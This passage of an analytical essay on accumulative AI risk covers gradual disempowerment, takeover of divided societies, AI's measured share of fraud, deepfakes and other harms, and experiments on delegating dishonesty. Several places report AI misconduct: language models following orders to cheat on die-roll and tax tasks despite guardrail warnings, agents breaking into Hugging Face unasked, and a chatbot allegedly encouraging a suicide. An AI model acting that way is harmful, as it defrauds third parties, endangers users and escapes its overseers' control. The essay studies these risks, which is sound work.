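These routes are plausible, but the importance of a risk factor depends on the size of the risk it increases. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. If rivalry over AI raised that chance by half, a hypothetical figure, it would add 1 in 2,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that current AI could affect humanity's survival, but they don't estimate how much it raises any of these risks, so they don't show that the effect is large.

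In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) looks more closely at how the harms might interact. In a polycrisis, several crises make one another worse, so they do more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. Bales assumes that no one country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has insatiable goals. Many people who reject the takeover scenario could accept all three assumptions. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

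He emphasises that these harms interact by damaging society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can create a group of ambitious people who see no place for themselves in the existing order and can find popular support for overthrowing it. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people most able to fix a problem may have the least reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder to agree that there is a problem at all.

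The WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service in 2017 cost £92 million. The same attack at the height of the pandemic, when hospitals had hardly any spare capacity, would presumably have done far more harm.

Harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves out such cases, along with benefits such as better defences against hackers, because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA plans for failures it doesn't expect. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to study.

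He describes three ways it could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people or states might gain lasting control of everyone else. Competing organisations might hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody was in charge. Or AI systems might take over a society too divided to stop them, which they could do with less capability than they would need to take over a healthy one. The last possibility connects the accumulative view with Joseph Carlsmith's argument, because it is a reason to assign a higher probability to his fifth premise, that a failure of control would grow until nearly everyone had permanently lost power.

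### Why small harms need not have small effects

If AI makes people slightly more willing to cheat, the result could be a large increase in cheating. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this can happen in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

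Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

The thresholds don't have to be so neatly spaced. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he made the thresholds vary more widely, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, nearly everyone rioted.

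The same reasoning applies to norms against cheating. Suppose 100 sellers on a shopping site would rather not post fake reviews but will do so once enough of their rivals do. They have the same thresholds as the crowd that didn't riot, so one seller cheats, and two others will join in only after seeing two rivals cheat. Then a chatbot makes fake reviews almost free, and one of those two becomes willing to cheat after seeing a single rival do it. The other now sees two rivals cheating and joins in, and the cheating spreads until all 100 sellers are doing it. The thresholds are invented, so the example illustrates how a norm could break down but doesn't measure AI's effect on any real norm.

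In the model, AI can also influence many people without changing how they behave. If one seller cheats and the other 99 all have thresholds of at least ten, AI could lower each of those thresholds by five without causing any more sellers to cheat. AI's effect on individuals is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a whole society, which may be larger or smaller.

### When institutions no longer need people

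The scenarios above mostly involve societies that are visibly in trouble. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a society that might seem to be doing well. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't function without people's work and thought. If AI replaces people in most roles, these systems will no longer depend on people, and people will find it harder to steer them deliberately.

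The argument starts with the economy. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of the money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to serve them. A company that keeps people in charge on principle may lose business to one that doesn't. Wages might rise for a while, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

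States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even harsh rulers some reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order, a dependence that coup plotters would also like to escape.

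The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most content, a harmful idea could keep spreading regardless of what it did to people. Bailey and Schneider raise a related worry in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, and want both sides to stop arguing about the Terminator and pay attention to people's freedom to think.

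Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would come to depend on the state just as the state was coming to depend less on them. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby against the tax. In the researchers' account, nobody has to plan the outcome, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

The outcome could be mild or severe. People might stay comfortable but lose influence over society's direction, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the severe version as a sequence that starts with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to meet their basic needs. According to the paper, no single system causes the harm, so much of the remedy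 will probably come from how societies integrate AI and provide for people, and less from how the systems are designed. Whether it would be a catastrophe for people to lose influence but stay comfortable is partly a moral question, like Carlsmith's sixth premise.

Rentier states are fair evidence that governments neglect people they don't need, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour. Retired people are harder for the argument to explain. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and that no country has ever consisted entirely of pensioners. Still, both cases suggest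 that good institutions can keep serving people long after the economic reason to do so has weakened. It is less clear whether they could keep doing this while competing with countries that had stopped serving their people.

### Would societies recover?

Societies have recovered from terrible damage before. American democracy survived the Depression, when about a quarter of workers had no job, and by the mid-1950s West Germany and Japan were producing more than they had before the war. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than earlier civilisations that collapsed, and cites Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. But Covid is doubtful evidence, because the same connections let scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and companies produce vaccines within a year. Her reply is stronger if the whole world collapses together, because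 no unharmed country would be left to give the kind of help that West Germany and Japan got from America.

Kulveit and colleagues answer this better by arguing that past regimes that treated people terribly still depended on them. Such regimes therefore tended to fall or reform when they could no longer meet people's basic needs. A system that ran on AI would not depend on people in this way. If that is right, past recoveries are a weaker guide than they seem, because they relied on regimes' need for people, which AI could remove.

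Even so, people can lose influence and later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of surviving people: they have lost meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Most of the mechanisms above explain only how people could lose influence.

Suppose the shopping site bans the chatbot after all 100 sellers have started cheating, and every threshold returns to its old value. The cheating continues, because each seller can see 99 rivals doing it and nobody's threshold is higher than 99. But if the site then punishes cheating enough to raise every threshold by one, the seller with the highest threshold stops, then the next, until nobody cheats. This assumes that sellers can see what their rivals do and can stop as easily as they started. The harm outlasts its cause, but an authority willing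 to be stricter than before can still undo it. The harm would be permanent only if something also disabled that authority.

Collapse and gradual disempowerment would lead to catastrophe in ways that partly conflict. A collapse that cut off electricity would also shut down data centres, so AI would stop adding to the damage. Survivors could then rebuild unless something else prevented it, such as a nuclear winter or an engineered disease, in which case the argument again depends on risk factors. Gradual disempowerment requires the data centres to keep running and the institutions that use them to stay strong. Bales notes that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a breakdown could let a dictator take over and build a powerful state. This seems the most coherent way to combine the two accounts, but it needs more steps than either alone.

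Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the ways people would organise to stop their society's decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China controls its companies more tightly.

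This is a good criticism of how smoothly the scenarios run. In Kasirzadeh's surveillance example, people do resist, but the only effect is more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect resistance to fail. Governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and countries that limited AI could fall behind those that didn't. The first reason applies mainly once the police and army rely on AI, so resistance has a better chance before then. Jedlička doesn't find resistance entirely reassuring either. He thinks people who depend on the AI industry could come into conflict with people it has displaced, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. If he is right, a quiet decline is less likely and open conflict more likely.

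### What would count against it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could test their account, including labour's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much elections and other democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Suppose AI came to do most of the paid work in a country, and for decades afterwards households kept their share of spending and voters could still impose policies that AI companies opposed. That would be strong evidence that institutions can keep serving people without depending on them. A fall in labour's share would not by itself confirm the account, since people might make up the loss through shareholdings, pensions or public payments.

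Recovery time would be more informative for the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Bales. If AI is wearing down society's resilience, countries that use it heavily should take longer and longer to recover from cyberattacks, bank failures and epidemics of similar size. If they recover at least as fast as before, the harms may be real, but they aren't accumulating in the way the view requires.

People's growing reliance on AI advice is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, finds that deferring to an AI disempowers people only if it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. It does identify a possible link to gradual disempowerment, if human-AI teams whose work reflects such distorted values outcompete people working alone.

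Supporters of the accumulative view risk explaining away any good news, because growth and high living standards could hide a loss of people's influence, and rising wages could come before a collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that finding early warning signs of a critical threshold is still an open problem. The view would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance at what level of automation they would expect a country's people to lose influence.

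## How much harm AI does today beside what people do without it

To judge whether AI's practical harms are accumulating, we need to know the human baseline for each one, which is how much of that harm people would cause without AI. People committed fraud and forgery and lied about elections before ChatGPT, so only the harm above the baseline can be attributed to AI.

### The attributable share

The part of a harm that would not have happened without AI is its attributable share:

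attributable share = (observed harm − harm expected without AI) ÷ observed harm

If a city has 100 cases of blackmail in a year and would have had 90 without AI, the share due to AI is 10 per cent. It would still be 10 per cent if all 100 blackmailers had used a chatbot to write their threats, because 90 of them would otherwise have written their own. The opposite case is a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and would never have learned to do it by hand. The app does only a small part of the crime, but the crime would not have happened without it.

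Nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without AI, but researchers can estimate it from the years before AI spread, from people or places that use less of it, or from experiments that expose some people to AI at random. AI can also prevent harm. The US Treasury, for example, credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. If AI prevents more harm than it causes, its net contribution to harm is negative.

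### American internet crime in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It classes 22,364 of those complaints (2.2 per cent) as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million (4.3 per cent of the total). According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the bureau had not published such figures before, so they can't be compared with earlier years.

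| Crime type | AI-related share of complaints | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
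| All internet crime | 2.2% | 4.3% | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Much of the roughly twofold difference in the bottom row comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making each fraud more lucrative. Investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, makes up 71 per cent of AI-related losses but 41 per cent of all losses. Within romance fraud and fake technical support, the AI-related cases cost victims less than average. Frauds using the cloned voice of a relative in distress, probably the best-known kind of AI fraud, accounted for a little over $5 million in losses.

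"AI-related" is also a loose label. The FBI applies it to complaints that mention artificial intelligence. That would include a complaint from a man who lost his savings to a website advertising an AI trading robot, even if the robot never existed and the thieves used no AI.

Other cases go uncounted because victims don't notice that AI was used. Someone who exchanges messages with a supposed investment adviser for three months can't tell whether a chatbot wrote them. The FBI thinks there are many such victims, citing AI-related investment losses of $632 million against total investment losses of more than $8 billion. That is plausible, but the gap would be the same if most swindlers hadn't used AI. AARP, the American organisation for older people, adds that victims often don't report fraud at all. This makes the true losses larger but doesn't necessarily change AI's share of them.

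The main reason to lower the estimate is that many of these frauds would have happened anyway. Cryptocurrency investment scams took $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour. A gang with hundreds of forced workers can already carry on thousands of conversations at once. If it also uses a chatbot, it may reach more victims, or it may defraud the same number with fewer workers. In the second case, AI replaces some of the workers but causes none of the losses.

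The share of losses attributable to AI is the fraction in which criminals used AI, multiplied by the fraction of those that would not have occurred without it. Neither fraction is known. If criminals used AI only in the recorded 4.3 per cent of losses, and one in five of those would not have occurred without it, the attributable share is about 0.9 per cent. If they used it in half of all losses, and the one-in-five rate still holds, the share is 10 per cent. Both results fit the published figures, so the attributable share could be lower or higher than the recorded 4.3 per cent.

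Comparing total losses with earlier years avoids having to identify AI in each case, but the result depends on the assumed trend. Reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. If losses had kept rising by the same dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, leaving about 7 per cent of the actual total that AI could account for. If they had kept rising by the same percentage, they would have reached almost $40 billion, about twice the actual total, leaving no increase to attribute to AI. Neither projection is very reliable, because the pandemic pushed people online in the earlier period and cryptocurrency prices moved a great deal in both. But losses did not visibly jump when generative AI arrived.

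### Homicide and war

The latest official homicide rate, in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), is 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, or roughly 415,000 deaths. According to figures from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and UN Women in Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025*, 78,000 women and girls were murdered in 2025. They made up 19 per cent of all victims, which implies a total of about 410,000. *Homicide Is a Bigger Killer Than Armed Conflict and Terrorism Combined* (Weiss, 2023) reports the last worldwide total that UNODC stated directly, a higher figure of 458,000 for 2021.

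None of these figures shows whether AI was involved. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), the guide to its data, sorts victims by the context of the killing, their relationship to the killer and the weapon, and has no category for software. If a man asked a chatbot how to avoid arrest and then shot his wife, the statistics would record the firearm and the relationship but not the chatbot. The guide also defines homicide as the killing of one person by another with intent to kill or seriously injure, so a death that a machine caused without anyone intending serious harm would not be counted.

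The trend at least limits how large AI's effect could be. The homicide rate was 5.9 in 2015 and, according to Professional Security, still 5.8 in 2021, so most of the fall came after that. AI might have added some killings to a total that was falling for other reasons. Tens of thousands of extra murders would be hard to miss, but a few hundred could easily go unnoticed because many countries report late or never and UNODC fills the gaps with estimates.

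Deaths in war have gone the other way. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the yearly release from its conflict data programme, counts about 244,600 people killed in organised violence in 2025, which makes it the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. At least 94,700 died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 died in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as the year before. The researchers blame that rise mainly on massacres after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. (These totals shouldn't simply be added to the homicide figures, since a killing in a fight between Mexican drug cartels could appear in both.)

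AI plays some part in these wars, but no one can yet measure how large it is. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance could raise the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. The number of extra deaths could be much smaller than that improvement suggests, because an army whose drones miss can send more of them or use artillery. The UN Statistics Division breaks down civilian deaths by weapon, with heavy weapons and explosives causing 41 per cent and small arms 39 per cent in the conflicts where investigators could tell. A family killed by a bomb after Lavender had picked out the father would be counted under heavy weapons and explosives, so these figures don't show how many deaths involved AI.

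Estimates of the harm people do without AI are uncertain by more than any plausible AI effect. The UN Statistics Division reports that documented civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23 per cent in 2025, to 37,163, while Uppsala University recorded a steep rise in killings of civilians that year. The UN counts deaths it can document directly, and documenting them is hardest in places like El Fasher.

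### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence that AI adds to harm is strongest for fake sexual images. People have been able to make these with photo-editing software for decades, but it took skill and time. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok, the chatbot on X, had generated over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The sample was large enough for the total to be roughly right. But the group didn't establish how many of the adults were real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

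Surveys come closer to counting victims. Thorn, a nonprofit that sells software for detecting child abuse images, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them. UNICEF and its partners ran national household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries and estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children there had been victims in the past year. Children may not know such pictures exist or be able to tell whether AI made them, so these figures could be too high or too low.

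In 2023, Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 2.2 per cent had been victims of fake sexual imagery, while 22.6 per cent had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, which includes threats to share real pictures. Fakes had therefore affected about a tenth as many people as image-based sexual abuse overall. That ratio has probably risen since.

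The growth is clearest in child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that finds and removes it, identified 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts may have searched harder in 2025, but that can't explain most of a 260-fold increase. Over the same period, its confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of every kind rose by 7 per cent, to 312,030. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, many from people threatened with the release of sexual pictures, and only 1,764 of the complaints mentioned AI. Abusers still mostly use real images, but AI also lets them target people who never took sexual pictures of themselves.

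### False content around elections

Counting incidents shows how often people use AI in elections but not what difference it makes. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists who study online information, counted 215 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections and found it in about four fifths of the countries that held competitive elections. Narayanan and Kapoor took 78 cases from a database kept by the magazine Wired and asked what would have happened without AI. Half of the cases weren't meant to deceive anyone. In the rest, they judged that the people responsible could have cheaply produced something similar without AI, such as a misleading caption or a slowed-down video. But both already thought the danger was exaggerated, and they looked only at cases that journalists had noticed.

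Chatbots that talk with voters may change campaigning more than forged pictures do, because no campaign could afford a patient, well-read canvasser for every voter. Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well such chatbots persuade in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), with randomised experiments on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

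Human campaigners change very few votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on Americans' votes in general elections is zero. AI could therefore be far better than human campaigners and still change few votes. The people in Lin's experiments had also agreed to discuss politics with an AI, whereas most voters can end the conversation.

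Accuracy may matter more to social order than votes do. In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that tuned a chatbot only to win people over could therefore spread falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie. These experiments are good evidence of what AI can do to political argument, but they don't establish that AI increased false belief in any real election.

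### Chatbots and self-harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families have brought similar cases against OpenAI and Character.AI. The conversations survive, so a court may be able to decide what a chatbot contributed to one death, but individual cases can't show whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides.

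About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 9 in every 100,000, according to the World Health Organization. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the world's average rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody, and many would have used it shortly before. If it raised the risk among its users by 1 per cent, about 700 more people would die each year, and the increase would not be noticeable in any national statistics.

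OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is around 1.2 million people a week. Giving them good answers is very important, but the estimate doesn't measure whether the conversations leave them safer or less safe.

Clinical records show apparent harm from chatbots, but not how common it is. Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 patients whose use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions and suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Doctors write down only what they hear about and think relevant, so the true number is probably much higher. The search also had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

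The evidence of benefit is no better than the evidence of harm. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study relied on existing users' own accounts, and people harmed by the chatbot may have stopped using it before the survey. It is therefore unknown whether companion chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide overall, but that uncertainty does not excuse any company whose product encouraged someone to die.

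### Early-career jobs

There is at least a large and detailed record for jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

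A gap of 19 per cent doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these people are out of work. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, one group shrinks and the other grows, so the gap widens even though she has a job.

It also doesn't show that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare workers within the same firm, so a bad year for a company can't explain the gap, since it would affect exposed and unexposed staff alike. But something else might have hit young programmers in particular. Technology companies hired too many of them in 2021, and borrowing became much more expensive in 2022. In *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated Before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues found in American unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. They also found,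 from millions of LinkedIn profiles, that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering those occupations at lower rates.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their data ruled out an average effect of more than a per cent or two. The result may not hold outside Denmark, a small country with its own labour laws, and an average over workers of all ages could hide harm to the youngest. The data also end before AI agents could do hours of programming unsupervised.

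Frank's evidence is the strongest against the claim that ChatGPT alone caused the decline, because it shows that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. But it explains the start of the decline better than its persistence. American interest rates fell in 2024 and 2025 and the hiring boom of 2021 is over, so a gap that came only from those causes should have begun to close by the summer of 2026. It seems likely that something else started the decline and AI has since added to it, but these studies don't show how much.

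### Added, altered or unmeasured

Sexual deepfakes are the only harm here that AI has demonstrably increased on a large scale. A high share of these fakes must be attributable to AI, since very few people made them when it took skill, although real images still account for most image-based abuse. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are also largely attributable to AI, because no person had decided to attack Hugging Face, but they did little damage. Harm to early-career employment comes next. AI has probably increased it, but economists still dispute by how much.

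As far as anyone can tell, AI has so far changed the form of fraud and election lies more than their quantity. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because it rests on seeing no jump in totals that were already rising fast, and on what Narayanan and Kapoor thought liars would have done without AI. Everything the FBI has published is compatible with AI accounting for several per cent of the $20.877 billion lost to fraud, which would be a large amount of stolen savings.

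No one can yet measure AI's effect on suicide, homicide and war, the harms that kill people. Murderers and armies killed well over 600,000 people in 2025, nearly all with guns, bombs, knives and other weapons that need no AI. On present evidence, human violence without AI is a far larger threat to life than anything AI has been shown to add. But official records don't record whether AI played a part in that violence, so they wouldn't show it if that part were growing.

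## Whether people behave worse when they use AI

Crime figures also can't show whether AI makes people more willing to do wrong, because they don't separate people who would have cheated anyway from people who would have been honest on their own but let a machine cheat for them. AI has changed the behavior of only the second group. That possibility is more worrying because moral order depends on most people restraining themselves when nobody is watching.

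In *Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals* (2021), the behavioural scientists Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan described four roles in which a machine or a person can affect someone's conduct. A role model sets an example, an adviser recommends a course of action, a partner joins in, and a delegate acts on someone's behalf. They thought AI role models and advisers might not yet be more corrupting than human ones. They were more worried about AI partners and delegates, because people can profit from what the AI does and still feel good about themselves.

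### Cheating through a delegate

The best evidence so far concerns delegating tasks to AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

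The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them. Those who used a machine gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | about 75% |
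| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

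Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money without saying how. Similarly, a landlord could use rent-setting software to take part in price fixing without having to propose a deal to anyone. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the maker of one such program, alleging that it helped landlords fix prices. The company had advertised the program as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

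The fall in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The vague goal did make people less honest, though. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

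The fall to 75 per cent with explicit rules surprised the researchers. Vagueness can't explain this part of the fall, because an explicit rule makes clear what its author wants. Some people seem to behave worse just because someone or something else does the reporting.

These two studies don't show that machines are worse than human delegates in this respect, because neither let participants set a dial for a human agent. Managers have long given people vague goals. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff aggressive sales targets, and staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose the agents who gave away least. The "machine" in the dial experiment was a very simple program, so the result is about how people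 give instructions and has little to do with the machine's intelligence.

### Whether the delegate obeys

People can instruct a language model in the same words they would use with a person, so researchers can compare the two kinds of request directly. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, for both human and machine agents. The writers described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

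The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents and follow instructions, but many refused to cheat and reported the true rolls. By contrast, when told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent.

A further study used a tax game, in which dishonesty had a more obvious victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 per cent. The models complied less often than they had with the die, perhaps because tax evasion is widely known to be wrong. They carried out about 60 per cent of orders to cheat fully, compared with about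 95 per cent with the die. Human agents carried out between about 25 and 40 per cent of such orders across the two tasks.

People might have worded their instructions to machines more bluntly, so the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other. The machines still followed the instructions, and many of the humans still refused.

Of the 390 die-roll instructions for machines, 55 asked for full cheating. At that rate, 100 people would give about 14 such orders. Machines would carry out about 13 of them, while human agents would carry out about four to six. AI can therefore more than double the amount of full cheating even if people's requests are no more dishonest. People have a similar worry, on a larger scale, about machines replacing soldiers in a coup, because a subordinate's conscience is one of the things that stops a bad order.

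Comparing AI with a human agent is only appropriate for tasks that people would otherwise have delegated to someone else. Without AI, most people would fill in their own expenses claims. In the die-roll task, 95 per cent of people were honest when they did the task themselves. Cheap AI could therefore increase dishonesty just by leading people to delegate many tasks they used to do themselves. However, 74 per cent of the people who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Delegating to software may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could deter some people from cheating.

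### What guardrails changed

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a short warning would stop the models from obeying. One warning said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a third prohibited misreporting. They put each warning either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request.

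Only the outright prohibition at the end of the user's request worked well with all four models. With the other five combinations, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task. Warnings were more effective in the tax game, where most of those added to the user's request led to mostly honest behaviour, except with Llama.

A company that wants its product to behave well would find this hard to apply, because it would have to foresee each kind of cheating, write a specific ban and attach it to the request of the person who wants to cheat. A general statement of good values would be much easier to use, but it was much less effective.

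All four models are now old, and their successors may obey orders to cheat more or less often. GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to restrain, so there is no reason to assume that newer models refuse more. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had no order to cheat, so AI can act dishonestly even when users don't ask it to.

### Advice to cheat

When AI only gives advice, the person still makes the final decision. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, tested whether dishonest advice works better when it comes from AI. They paid people to write advice that would persuade a reader either to report a die roll honestly or to report a six. They then trained GPT-J, a small language model, on this advice to write similar texts, and removed incoherent texts from both sources. In the experiment, 1,817 people each rolled a die in private and could earn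 between 50p and £3 depending on the number they reported. Some of them read the advice before reporting.

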